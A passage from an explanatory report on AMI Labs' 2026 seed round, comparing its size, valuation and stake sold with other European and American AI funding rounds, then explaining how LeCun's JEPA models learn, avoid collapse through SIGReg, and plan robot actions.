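- **Stake sold:** 22.7% of AMI and 21.6% of Ineffable.

Investors therefore valued Ineffable about 13% higher than AMI, and the founders of each company gave up a little over a fifth of it. Ineffable raised about $70 million more than AMI. Its $1.1 billion figure looks rounded to the nearest hundred million, so the true gap could be from about $20 million to $120 million, but Ineffable's round was larger even at the low end.

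The claim to the new record came from much the same kind of source as the claim to the old one. Quartz attributes it to Ineffable, and Cooley was working for the company. UKTN and Reuters stated it as fact. There is no good reason to doubt it, because the only round close enough to challenge it was AMI's, whose size was already well known.

The 48 days run from AMI's announcement to Ineffable's. The gap is 39 days if counted from 19 March, PitchBook's closing date for AMI's round, but that compares one deal's closing date with the other's announcement date.

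### Emulate and the European Union record

Another British laboratory, Emulate, came close to joining the list in September 2026. It was in advanced talks to raise up to $700 million in a seed round, according to *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026). Jack Parker-Holder, Matthew McGill and Philip Ball had founded it the month before. All three had worked on world models at Google DeepMind, where Parker-Holder was a leading researcher on Genie 3, which turns a written description into a 3D environment that users can explore. Emulate is therefore a much closer scientific rival to AMI than Ineffable is.

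Index Ventures and Lightspeed were to lead the round. Dina notes that the Financial Times reported a pre-money valuation of $3.7 billion and Bloomberg reported one of $3 billion. The difference equals the $700 million that Emulate hoped to raise, so the larger number may be the post-money valuation. The investors would get 18.9% of the company at a pre-money valuation of $3 billion and 15.9% at $3.7 billion.

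The parties had not agreed the terms when the story appeared, and by early December there was no report that the deal had closed. Even the full $700 million would be about a third less than AMI raised, so Emulate would not take the European record. It could not take the European Union record however much it raised, because it is in the United Kingdom, which left the Union in 2020.

For the same reason, Ineffable's round did not end AMI's lead within the EU, and AMI very probably still held that record in early December 2026. Kahn was still describing Ineffable's seed as Europe's largest on 7 September. If that is right, any EU company that had overtaken AMI by then must have raised an amount in the narrow range between $1.03 billion and $1.1 billion. Tech.eu's *European startup funding Q3 2026* (2026) puts the total for all European seed rounds that quarter at €787 million, less than AMI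 raised alone, though the count may miss deals from the last days of September. Neither source covers October and November, but a seed round of more than €890 million in those months would have been hard to miss.

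## How does it compare with other large AI rounds in Europe?

AMI's round was very large for a seed, but several older European AI companies raised more in 2025 and 2026. Most of them had spent years building products and already had customers. They also sold smaller stakes, between 10% and 15% where the figures are public, compared with AMI's 22.7%.

### The largest rounds side by side

The table lists AMI's round with the largest equity rounds of five other European AI companies, plus Mistral's earlier Series C.

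| Company | Date | Stage | Amount | Post-money valuation | Stake sold | Product or revenue at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI, Paris | September 2025 | Series C | €1.7 billion | €11.7 billion | 14.5% | Paid language models and a chat assistant |
| Wayve, London | 25 February 2026 | Series D | $1.2 billion | $8.6 billion | 14.0% | Self-driving software on test, with a Nissan contract |
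| Nscale, London | 9 March 2026 | Series C | about $2 billion | $14.6 billion | 13.7% | Data centres; revenue of $140.6 million in the first half of 2026 |
| AMI Labs, Paris | 10 March 2026 | Seed | $1.03 billion | $4.53 billion | 22.7% | None |
| Helsing, Munich | 13 July 2026 | Series E | $1.8 billion | $18 billion | 10.0% | Attack drones and battlefield software |
| Mistral AI, Paris | 8 September 2026 | Series D | €3 billion | €21.3 billion | 14.1% | More than 125 large business customers |
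| Isomorphic Labs, London | 17 November 2026 | Series C | $5 billion | Undisclosed | Unknown | Drug-design software; no drug in human trials |

Two of the stakes are based on weak evidence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, gives €11.7 billion as the Series C valuation but doesn't specify whether that includes the new money. If it doesn't, Mistral sold 12.7%. The only source for Helsing's $18 billion valuation being post-money is a machine-written summary on a Chinese financial site, 金融界 (2026), *18亿美元E轮融资完成*. If the valuation is pre-money, Helsing sold 9.1%. Either way, AMI sold a much bigger share, as young companies usually must when they want to raise a lot relative to their valuation.

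Wayve is the nearest match in size. Founded in 2017, it makes software that learns to drive from examples and licenses it to carmakers. By the time of its round, it had tested the software in more than 500 cities and agreed to supply Nissan, whose first cars with the system are due from fiscal year 2027 (Wayve, 2026). AMI was valued at more than half as much when it was 85 days old. Wayve gives its total as $1.5 billion, but Uber will pay about $300 million of that only as robotaxi deployments reach agreed milestones. Wayve's London rides on Uber, with a human supervising the car, began after the fundraising, according to a later announcement (Wayve, 2026).

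### Nscale and Isomorphic Labs

Nscale, which announced its round the day before AMI, builds data centres and rents out their computing power. This is a very different business from AMI's, and it requires huge sums for buildings and chips before customers pay. The Next Web's *Nscale raises $2bn Series C at $14.6bn valuation* (2026) reports the company's claim to the largest Series C in Europe but advises caution, rightly, because Mistral's €1.7 billion Series C was also worth about $2 billion. Aker, the Norwegian industrial group that co-led Nscale's round, said in a stock-exchange notice (2026) that the proceeds were "about" $2 billion, including an earlier SAFE.

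A SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity, lets an investor pay now and receive shares at the next priced round, often at a discount. Nscale had closed this SAFE in October 2025, so part of the March money dated from five months earlier. The Next Web also says that Nscale had raised over $4.5 billion in equity since September 2025, but its Series B and Series C add up to $3.1 billion. The total reaches $4.5 billion only if it includes a $1.4 billion loan.

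Nscale has since borrowed much more, raising $3.36 billion in convertible notes in September 2026, including $1 billion that Nvidia was to pay in November (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point*). The notes are not in the table because they remain debt until Nscale lists in New York. EconoTimes' *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* (2026) reports an estimated net loss of $1.69 billion for the first nine months of the year and $5.52 billion of debt. Revenue alone is therefore a poor guide to how safe an investment is. AMI had no sales in March but also had no data centres to pay for.

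Isomorphic Labs is a better comparison for judging whether AMI was unusual in raising so much before it had proved anything. Demis Hassabis founded Isomorphic within Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2021 to design medicines with AI. Isomorphic Labs (2026) reports positive preclinical results, from before any tests in people, and says that its new $5 billion round will help take its first drugs into trials. Taylor (2026), in *Isomorphic Labs raises $5B series C months after $2.1B round*, notes that this was its second multibillion-dollar financing in six months. Together with its first round of $600 million and the $2.1 billion round, Isomorphic has raised $7.7 billion, about seven and a half times what AMI raised.

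But Isomorphic had five years of work behind it, pharmaceutical partners and a rich parent company that kept investing. Its investors also had the example of AlphaFold, the protein-structure program from Google DeepMind for which Hassabis shared a Nobel prize. They were still funding research, but they had more evidence to judge it by than AMI's investors had. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the company declined to disclose its valuation, so outsiders can't compare it with AMI's.

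### How Mistral's search for $3.5 billion ended

Mistral, the other Paris company often mentioned alongside AMI, held the European seed record in 2023. On 12 June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Mistral was in talks to raise €3 billion (about $3.5 billion) at a valuation of around €20 billion. Deutscher (2026), in *Mistral reportedly seeking $3.5B funding round amid physics AI push*, repeated the report and noted that no investors had been named.

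On 8 September, Mistral announced a €3 billion Series D led by Samsung. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* gives the post-money valuation as "more than €21 billion", and Journal du Net's *Mistral lève trois milliards d'euros et se valorise 21,3 milliards d'euros* (2026) gives it as €21.3 billion. Stanciuc treats this as an increase on the €20 billion discussed in the summer. That is correct if the earlier figure included the new money. If it didn't, the valuation fell slightly, because Mistral's pre-money valuation in September was €18.3 billion.

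Mistral's valuation rose by 82% in a year, from €11.7 billion to €21.3 billion, which is widely described as nearly doubling. But €3 billion of the second figure is cash that investors had just put in. Subtracting the new cash again gives the pre-money valuation, which was 56% above the €11.7 billion. That is closer to what someone who bought shares in 2025 had gained on paper.

Mistral also borrowed about $830 million in March 2026 for a data centre near Paris. AMI had no data centre to borrow against at the time. Together with the Series D, the debt brings Mistral's new money for the year to roughly €3.7 billion, about four-fifths of it equity.

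Mistral called its €3 billion Series D the largest equity round that any European technology firm had completed. Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026) attributes the claim to Mistral without endorsing it. Isomorphic's $5 billion round (roughly €4.3 billion) overtook Mistral's 70 days later. AMI's record for Europe's largest seed round had lasted 48 days.

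Mistral may also become a competitor. Deutscher describes its plans for "physics AI", models that predict physical processes such as the flow of air around a car so that engineers can test designs in simulation. In May it bought Emmi, a start-up in that field. Mistral's customers include Airbus and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, and LeCun also wants AMI to sell to manufacturers and aerospace companies. Mistral's physics models differ in design from ordinary LLMs, so the distinction between the two Paris companies, that Mistral predicts text and AMI predicts the physical world, is less clear than it was in March.

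### How one deal distorts the totals

European tech companies raised €20.2 billion in 855 deals in the first quarter of 2026, according to Tech.eu, and €1.4 billion of that was seed money. AMI's €890 million round was about 64% of the seed money and 4% of the total.

| First quarter of 2026 | With AMI | Without AMI |
|---|---|---|
| Seed funding | €1.4 billion | about €510 million |
| All funding | €20.2 billion | about €19.3 billion |
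| Seed funding as a share of all funding | 6.9% | 2.6% |

European seed funding in the first quarter of 2026 was more than twice the 2025 quarterly average of about €600 million, but only because of AMI's round. Without it, funding was about 15% below that average, and still somewhat lower after allowing for the rounding in Tech.eu's total.

Onodrim Industries, a Dutch defence company, is second to AMI on Tech.eu's list of large seed rounds. It raised €40 million, less than a twentieth of AMI's total. The nine companies below AMI in the top ten raised about €165 million between them.

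Tech.eu also writes that 6.9% of the companies closed seed rounds. Seed rounds accounted for exactly 6.9% of the money, so the figure almost certainly refers to euros rather than companies. Seed rounds are small and numerous, so they probably made up a much larger share of the 855 deals.

AMI's round distorts the total for European tech funding far less, but a few giant AI deals together have a similar effect. The rounds of Wayve, Nscale and AMI, at their announced sizes, add up to $4.23 billion, about 18% of what European tech companies raised that quarter. Part of Nscale's amount belongs to 2025 because of the SAFE.

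### Does the round show that Europe can fund frontier AI?

European politicians and founders often speak of "sovereign" AI, meaning systems that Europe can build and run without depending on foreign companies, which is partly a matter of funding. AMI seems encouraging in this respect because it is based in Paris, three of its five co-leads are European firms, and Bpifrance is a shareholder. Denis Barrier of Cathay Innovation, which co-led the round, shares this favourable view of AMI's European roots.

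Few of the other large rounds had as much European leadership. ASML led Mistral's Series C, Aker co-led Nscale's round with a Dallas fund, and the London firm Balderton was one of three lead investors in Wayve's. American firms led the Helsing and Isomorphic rounds. AMI's round is good evidence that European venture firms can organise a billion-dollar deal, but weaker evidence that they can fund one, because almost none of its investors have disclosed their contributions. Europeans would have had to supply at least €445 million to provide half of the money, and there is no public record of whether they did.

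Dina (2026) takes a sceptical view in *Helsing raises $1.8bn at an $18bn valuation*, writing that Helsing sells European governments independence in defence while much of the money behind it is American, with JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs among the investors. The company responds, according to 金融界, that Europeans still own most of its shares. Both can be true, since the new investors bought about a tenth of Helsing, and even a round funded entirely from abroad would leave the rest of the ownership as it was. The concern is more serious over several rounds, as each one adds foreign holders and dilutes the early European ones.

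Helsing's round resembles AMI's in another way. Dina notes that it grew from a reported $1.2 billion in May to $1.8 billion while the valuation stayed at $18 billion, because investors wanted more shares than the company had planned to sell. If $18 billion was the post-money figure both times, the price per share fell by about 4%. Demand for shares in well-known European AI companies was strong in 2026, wherever the buyers came from.

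British ministers tend to treat foreign investment as an endorsement. Liz Kendall described Wayve's round as a sign of "international confidence in our brilliant AI sector". On this view, the priority is keeping the company, its staff and its taxes in Britain. That is a reasonable position on jobs, but it doesn't address who could decide to sell or move the company. AMI's founders are probably better protected than most against losing control of that decision, if they hold the ten-vote shares that the company's articles created in December. Isomorphic has less claim to independence because it began inside an American company that is still one of its main backers.

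Aker, a Norwegian group rather than a venture fund, became the largest shareholder in the British AI company Nscale. It invested $350 million in cash, enough for about 2.4% of the company at the round's valuation. But its holding was due to rise from 9.3% to about 23.9%, mostly because it exchanged its half of a Norwegian joint venture for Nscale shares and received others under an earlier agreement.

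Public money is starting to appear in the largest deals too. The Scaleup Europe Fund, which co-led Mistral's Series D, has roughly €5 billion. The European Commission set it up so that the continent's biggest technology companies would not have to raise money abroad. Stanciuc calls the fund's involvement the most significant feature of the round. But the fund is too small to finance many such rounds alone. Paying for all of Mistral's €3 billion would have used up 60% of it, and Isomorphic's round would have taken most of it. Samsung led the Mistral deal, and other investors included BlackRock and several American venture firms.

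Nvidia invested in AMI, Mistral, Wayve and Nscale, four of the six companies in the first table. According to Stanciuc's report on Nscale, Nvidia holds around $99 billion of shares in companies that buy its chips. Some of the money it invests in European AI therefore returns to it as sales. A larger European fund wouldn't by itself end these companies' dependence on an American supplier for the machines they train on.

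The gap with the United States is widest in valuations. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, raised $30 billion at a post-money valuation of $380 billion. The round was larger than the €20.2 billion that all European tech companies raised that quarter. Anthropic sold about 8% of itself, while Mistral sold 14% in September for roughly $3.5 billion. Much of the difference reflects Anthropic's far larger sales rather than a penalty for being European. Whatever the cause, Mistral's founders must give up more of their company for each billion they raise, and they need that money to buy the same chips as their American rivals.

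## How does it compare with the largest first rounds of American AI labs?

Anthropic already had large sales when it raised its $30 billion, so its valuation is a poor guide to what investors would pay for a company like AMI. The closer American comparisons are researcher-led labs, young AI companies founded by well-known scientists, which raise money for research before they have a product. The press often calls them "neolabs". AMI raised more than most of these labs did in their first rounds and sold a larger share than any of them whose terms are known. The share was larger mostly because of how much AMI raised, since its valuation was only slightly below those of several American labs.

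### The first rounds side by side

The table includes AMI and Ineffable for comparison. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Company | Date | Label | Amount | Post-money valuation | Stake sold | Staff | Founders' former posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | September 2024 | None given | $1 billion | about $5 billion | 20% | about 10 | Chief scientist of OpenAI |
| Thinking Machines Lab | July 2025 | Seed | $2 billion | $12 billion | 16.7% | – | Chief technology officer of OpenAI |
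| Periodic Labs | September 2025 | Seed | $300 million | – | – | – | Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Unconventional AI | December 2025 | Seed | $475 million | about $5 billion in earlier talks | roughly 10% | – | Head of AI at Databricks |
| Humans& | January 2026 | Seed | $480 million | $4.5 billion | 10.7% | – | Researchers at Anthropic, xAI and Google |
| AMI Labs | March 2026 | Seed | $1.03 billion | $4.53 billion | 22.7% | 12 | Chief AI scientist of Meta |
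| Ineffable Intelligence | April 2026 | Seed | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion | 21.6% | – | Head of reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind |
| Discovery Loop | December 2026 | Seed | $1.2 billion | about $10 billion in earlier talks | 11–12% | 43 | Chief scientist of Google |

The two European rows are the most reliable, because AMI published its terms in a press release and Ineffable's lawyers published theirs. The American valuations mostly come from press reports. Safe Superintelligence did not disclose its valuation, so the $5 billion figure comes from people close to the deal. *AI Startup Deal Watch*, a news aggregator, lists Humans& at $4.5 billion but doesn't specify whether that includes the new money.

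The table treats all the reported valuations as post-money. If they were pre-money, the stakes would shrink to 16.7% for Safe Superintelligence, 14.3% for Thinking Machines and 9.6% for Humans&, which would widen the gap with AMI.

Two of the rows rely on talks held before the deal. Temkin (2025) reported in *Sources* in October 2025 that Naveen Rao, the founder of Unconventional AI, was discussing raising $1 billion at a $5 billion valuation to build a new type of computer. Two months later, the company announced a raise of $475 million, which would have bought about a tenth of the company at close to the valuation discussed.

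Discovery Loop is the newest of the group. Jeff Dean, who joined Google in 1999 and co-founded its Google Brain research team, left in August 2026 to start it with three colleagues, according to BNN Bloomberg (2026). It builds AI agents that propose experiments, run them and learn from the results, beginning with research on machine learning itself. Dean (2026), in *Our Seed Round*, names Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures as the lead investors but gives no valuation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*, cites an August report by Business Insider of talks to raise about $1 billion at a valuation of around $10 billion. At that valuation, the $1.2 billion round would have bought investors 12% of the company if the $10 billion included the new money, or 10.7% if it did not.

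Alphabet also invested in Discovery Loop, as Google had in Ineffable, whereas Meta stayed out of AMI's round.

The table leaves out Recursive Superintelligence, another American lab that raised its first round in 2026, because firm terms aren't available. It is easy to confuse with Ricursive Intelligence, which raised a $300 million Series A around the start of the year.

### Why AMI sold a larger share

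The size of the stake a company sells depends on its valuation and on how much money it raises. A founder who sells 20% may have accepted a low valuation or may have wanted to raise a lot of money.

AMI sold more than twice as large a share of itself as Humans& did, mainly because it raised more money. Humans&'s $4.5 billion valuation includes the new cash. Its pre-money valuation was $4.02 billion, only 15% above AMI's $3.5 billion. If AMI had raised $480 million, as Humans& did, it would have sold 12.1% of the company at the same pre-money valuation. The size of AMI's round therefore accounts for nearly 11 of the 12 percentage points between the shares the two labs sold, and its lower valuation for little more than one.

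Thinking Machines raised almost twice as much as AMI but sold a smaller share of the company, because its pre-money valuation was about $10 billion, nearly three times AMI's. At AMI's pre-money valuation, Thinking Machines would have had to sell 36.4% of the company to raise $2 billion.

The next table shows the stake each lab would have sold if it had raised exactly $1.03 billion at its own pre-money valuation. This separates the effect of the valuation from the effect of the amount raised. The calculation assumes that raising a different amount would not have changed the valuation.

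| Company | Pre-money valuation | Stake sold | Stake for $1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | $3.5 billion | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $4 billion | 21.6% | 20.5% |
| Safe Superintelligence | about $4 billion | 20% | 20.5% |
| Humans& | $4.02 billion | 10.7% | 20.4% |
| Thinking Machines Lab | about $10 billion | 16.7% | 9.3% |

Four of the five labs are now within about two percentage points of each other. Thinking Machines is the exception, and Discovery Loop would also fall outside that range if its round closed near $10 billion. AMI's price was the lowest, but only by about an eighth.

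Judging by these five rounds, any discount for being in Europe was small compared with the valuation gap between Thinking Machines and the other four companies. AMI and Ineffable sold the largest shares, but investors valued Ineffable, in London, about as highly as Safe Superintelligence and Humans&. Five companies are too few to show whether a European discount exists, especially as their rounds span 19 months in which the market for AI shares changed a great deal.

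Investors seem to have valued labs with famous founders at roughly $4 billion, however much the labs planned to raise. AMI, Ineffable and Safe Superintelligence each raised $1 billion or more, so their valuations may have followed from the sums they wanted. But Humans& got a similar valuation when it raised $480 million, which didn't require one so high.

Founders of ordinary start-ups typically sell about 20% of their company in a seed round, according to Carta's *AI and Hardware Lead Hottest Startup Sectors for Seed*. Humans& and Unconventional AI are the exceptions by that standard, because they sold only half as much.

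### What a stake shows about bargaining power

When two similar labs raise the same amount, the founders who sell a smaller share get a better price, which usually means investors competed harder for the shares. In this sense, Thinking Machines' founders almost certainly had a stronger position than AMI's.

For AMI, however, the stake sold is a weak measure of the founders' bargaining power. Investors wanted more shares than the company had planned to sell, and AMI responded mainly by enlarging the round. The founders may have had no choice but to sell 22.7%, or they may have been able to get a higher price but preferred to raise more money from more investors.

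The percentage also doesn't measure control. AMI has shares that carry ten votes each, so its investors may hold a much smaller share of the votes than of the company. A 22.7% stake also gives less influence when it is split among dozens of shareholders. Carta found that the median lead investor now supplies 61% of a seed round, up from 51% a year earlier. An investor who supplied 61% of AMI's round would own almost 14% of the company. AMI had five co-leads, and even if they had split the whole round equally, each would own about 4.5%.

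A high valuation also doesn't always mean a good deal for the founders. Investors may agree to a higher price in return for a stronger liquidation preference, which doesn't reduce the founders' stake on paper but leaves them with much less money in a disappointing sale. Without the terms of AMI's shares and the American labs', it is impossible to tell whether Thinking Machines' price was as much better than AMI's as it looks.

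### One large round or two smaller ones

Founders who expect their company to become more valuable have a reason to raise a small first round, show some results, and then sell more shares at a higher price. Mirendil, a San Francisco lab that builds tools to automate AI research, did this within five months.

Mirendil launched in June 2026 with a $200 million seed round at a valuation of around $1 billion, according to Rojas's *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (2026). On 12 November Mirendil (2026) announced a further $1 billion, which it called a Series A. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the second round valued the company at $5 billion. By then Mirendil had trained its own coding model and begun testing a product privately.

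If both valuations were post-money, Mirendil sold 20% of the company each time, so the original shareholders kept 64% (80% of 80%) and gave up 36% to raise $1.2 billion. If both were pre-money, they gave up 30.6%. Raising the same amount in one round at AMI's valuation would have meant giving up 25.5%.

Raising money in stages therefore diluted the founders more, even though Mirendil's valuation rose about fivefold between the rounds. This was because Mirendil sold almost as large a share of the company in its small first round as AMI did in its own, for less than a fifth of the money. These calculations exclude a separate Nvidia investment of unknown size, which would have diluted the founders a little more.

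Mirendil did not necessarily choose badly. Its chief executive, Behnam Neyshabur, had co-led research teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but he was much less famous than LeCun, and there is no sign that anyone offered him a $3.5 billion valuation in June. The comparison shows that LeCun's reputation benefited AMI's other shareholders by letting the company skip a round at a low valuation.

Mirendil's $1 billion round is also nearly the same size as AMI's $1.03 billion seed, but it will not appear in any ranking of seed rounds because Mirendil had already called its smaller first round a seed.

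### Money per employee

AMI raised about $86 million for each of its twelve employees. Discovery Loop raised about $28 million per employee, and Safe Superintelligence raised roughly $100 million per employee if it had ten people.

| Company | Amount | Staff | Money per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | $1 billion | about 10 | about $100 million |
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | 12 | $86 million |
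| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion | 43 | $28 million |

These figures mostly reflect when each company announced its funding. AMI announced its round 85 days after it was registered, while it was still recruiting in four cities. Discovery Loop announced in December, almost four months after Dean and his colleagues left Google, and had by then held more than 400 in-person interviews. With 43 people, AMI would have had $24 million per person, slightly less than Discovery Loop.

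Salaries are only part of these labs' spending. They also spend heavily on computing power, and some expect AI agents to do work that would once have needed more staff. Dean writes that Discovery Loop has run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops", in which agents try to improve the company's own models and infrastructure. He also says its output per person is at least ten times what the team has seen elsewhere, "based on various metrics" that he doesn't name. Mirendil says one of its researchers, working with agents, trained a coding model from scratch in three and a half months, using less than $10 million of computing.

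AMI's $86 million per employee would pay for at least eight training runs of that size. AMI works on a different kind of model, so the comparison is only a rough guide to scale, but it suggests that a small staff could spend $1 billion without unusual salaries. A low headcount is therefore weak evidence that a lab raised more than it can use. The amount of computing its research needs is a better test, but none of the labs in the table published a budget when it announced its round.

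### How quickly very large seed rounds spread

For most of the past decade, a $100 million seed round would have been extraordinary. The largest of 2015 was $50 million, for a women's health company, according to PitchBook data that Garfinkle (2025) cites. As of April 2025, the largest that year was $200 million, for Lila Sciences. Three months later, Thinking Machines raised $2 billion.

2025 was also on course for a record number of smaller seed rounds. Crunchbase counted nearly 700 of $10 million or more that year (Institutional Investor, 2025). It called the idea of a very small seed round "rather retro", and also expected a record for rounds of at least $100 million.

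By January 2026, more than 40% of seed and Series A funding was going into deals of $100 million or more, according to Crunchbase data reported by Fortune (2026). The figure covers only the first weeks of the year, so a few deals could change it substantially. The article's three examples are Humans&, Ricursive Intelligence and Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, which raised $252 million. The three companies together raised $1.03 billion, the same amount AMI raised in March.

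Ordinary founders did not share in the venture capital boom of February 2026. Three giant deals made the month the biggest in the industry's history, but seed funding fell by about 11% from a year earlier, to $2.6 billion, according to Fortune (2026). AMI's round the following month equaled about 40% of that seed total.

Later figures show a similar pattern but measure slightly different things. *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (Dina, 2026) reports PitchBook's finding that rounds of $100 million or more took 87.5% of American venture money in the first six months of 2026. That figure covers every stage, including the very large late rounds of companies such as Anthropic, so the share for young companies alone was probably much lower.

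The newest figures for early rounds are for Series A. *Series A funding has skyrocketed in 2026. Founders aren't getting more chances* (Chittum, 2026) cites Crunchbase data showing that American start-ups raised $42 billion in such rounds from January to October, 60% more than a year earlier. The number of deals hardly changed from its recent average of about 1,200 a year, so nearly all of the increase came from larger rounds.

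Roseanne Wincek, co-founder of the venture firm Renegade Partners, told Chittum that large funds that invest at every stage have moved into early rounds. She said the difference between a $10 million cheque and a $50 million one is minor for a fund of that size. Engineers and computing have also become more expensive, so each company needs more money.

Wincek added that standards have risen for most founders, who now need about $1 million of annual recurring revenue to raise "a decent seed". The exceptions, she said, are founders with exceptional careers, who are "raising very large rounds with a deck and nothing else" (a deck is a set of slides for investors). AMI, which had no revenue, is clearly one of these exceptions. Its round shows what a handful of scientists could raise in 2026, but very little about the market that other new companies faced.

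### Where AMI ranked in the world

On 10 March 2026, AMI's round was the second-largest that any company had publicly called a seed, behind Thinking Machines' $2 billion. LeCun accurately called it "one of the largest seeds ever". Safe Superintelligence's round was $30 million smaller and would have ranked third if it counted as a seed.

Ineffable pushed AMI down to third in April. *The Biggest AI Startup Funding Rounds of 2026* (2026), a tally of 334 AI deals through August by the job board fastaijobs, lists 13 rounds of $1 billion or more. Only two of them, AMI's and Ineffable's, were seed rounds.

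Discovery Loop then overtook both on 2 December, which left AMI fourth. LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton were among the more than 200 individuals who invested in Dean's company.

| Rank in December 2026 | Company | Seed round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thinking Machines Lab | $2 billion |
| 2 | Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion |
| 3 | Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion |
| 4 | AMI Labs | $1.03 billion |

AMI's fourth place is a little less certain than its second place was in March. The fastaijobs tally covers only AI companies that disclosed their round sizes, and it ends before the autumn, when several labs were raising money. Emulate was seeking too little to overtake AMI, but a large, little-publicized seed round could still move AMI down a place.

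## What research are the investors paying for?

AMI had no product in March 2026, so its investors were paying for research. Most of that research concerns JEPA, LeCun's design for predicting abstract representations instead of pixels or words. The best evidence for it at the time came from Meta, whose researchers had used it to make robot arms pick up and move cups and boxes in unfamiliar rooms. The arms were slow and failed more than a quarter of the time. Since then, researchers in and around AMI have strengthened the theory and enabled the models to plan further ahead, but they have found that changing the background colour can ruin a model's performance.

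### How JEPA learns

LeCun proposed the design in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Colleagues at Meta then built versions of JEPA for images and video.

A JEPA has two main parts, both neural networks. The encoder, E, turns an observation such as a video frame into a representation, a list of numbers describing the frame. The predictor, P, uses that list to estimate the representation of something the model has not seen, either a hidden part of the same video or the next frame. If a robot is acting, the predictor also receives the action, such as moving the gripper five centimetres to the left.

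During training, the encoder also processes the real next frame, which provides the correct answer. For a current frame x, an action a and a next frame y, the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) is:

**Loss = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²**

The double bars mean the distance between two lists of numbers. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) uses this squared form, while other JEPA models add up the absolute differences.

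Suppose the encoder turns a picture of a cup on a table into just two numbers, (2, 1), which happen to match the cup's position. A robot pushes the cup one step to the right, and the new picture becomes (3, 1). If the predictor's estimate was (2.8, 1.1), the loss is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. Training adjusts both networks slightly to reduce the loss, then repeats this with a huge number of other frames.

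Because the loss compares representations, the encoder can leave out unpredictable details such as reflections on the cup. In an interview quoted in Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), LeCun said that a generative model "that predicts every detail of the future" will fail.

### Collapse and SIGReg

An encoder that can discard details can also discard everything. If it encodes every frame as (0, 0), the predictor can always output (0, 0), and the loss is zero. The model is then useless, because a cup on the table and a cup on the floor have the same encoding. Researchers call this failure collapse, and preventing it is one of the main difficulties in training a JEPA.

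*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta video model of the same name that uses two copies of the encoder. One learns in the usual way, while the other produces the correct answers. The second copy's settings are a slowly changing average of the first's, so training can't make the task easier by adjusting the answers directly. This works in practice, although Maes and colleagues note that theorists don't fully understand why. Other teams avoid collapse by using an already trained encoder and leaving it unchanged, but the model can then represent only what that encoder detects. PLDM, a model LeCun helped develop, trains everything together but needs a loss with seven terms, which are hard to balance.

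In November 2025, Randall Balestriero of Brown University and LeCun proposed a simpler remedy in *LeJEPA* (2025). They added a penalty called SIGReg (Sketched Isotropic Gaussian Regularization), which pushes the encoder to spread its descriptions out in a particular shape. With two numbers per description, that shape is a round cloud of points, densest in the middle and equally wide in every direction. A collapsed encoder puts every point in the same place and so receives a large penalty. The full loss becomes:

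**Total loss = prediction loss + λ × SIGReg**

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty, and LeWorldModel uses 0.1. Real descriptions contain hundreds of numbers or more, and the shape of a cloud is hard to check in so many dimensions. SIGReg therefore projects the cloud onto random lines (1,024 in LeWorldModel) and tests whether the points along each line form a bell curve. By a standard theorem, a cloud that passes this test on every possible line has the right overall shape.

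Balestriero and LeCun proved that this shape minimises the worst-case error on later tasks. They tested the method on more than 60 network designs, the largest with 1.8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and report that its core can be written in fewer than 50 lines of code. This was AMI's newest scientific asset when the fundraising began, but it was public, so any competitor could use it.

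*LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) shows that SIGReg doesn't reach its target shape in practice, and argues that the target is too strict because it conflicts with the other half of the loss. The paper's looser penalty, PolarReg, matched LeJEPA's accuracy on a standard image test with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. The criticism doesn't affect the basic idea of JEPA, but it suggests that outsiders can improve on AMI's methods quickly.

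### How a robot plans with the model

To plan, the robot needs a picture of the goal, which the encoder turns into a representation. For a plan of H actions, the planning program searches for the actions that minimise:

**Cost = ‖predicted representation after H actions − E(goal picture)‖²**

Suppose the cup in the earlier example is at (2, 1) and the goal picture shows it at (4, 2). The robot can push the cup one step to the right or one step away from itself, and it plans three pushes ahead. The table shows three of the eight possible plans. The predictor is slightly inaccurate, as a real one would be.

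| Plan | Predicted result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right | (4.9, 1.0) | 0.9² + 1.0² = 1.81 |
| Right, away, away | (2.9, 2.9) | 1.1² + 0.9² = 2.02 |
| Right, right, away | (3.9, 1.9) | 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 |

The program picks the last plan. The robot makes only the first push, then takes a new picture and plans again, which corrects some prediction errors before they add up.

Real planning involves far more possibilities. V-JEPA 2 describes each frame with about 360,000 numbers, none of which has a label such as "cup position". Each action of the robot arm consists of seven numbers for movement, rotation and grip. The program can't try every plan, so it tests a random batch, keeps the best, generates similar ones and repeats this several times.

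### What V-JEPA 2 could do when investors committed

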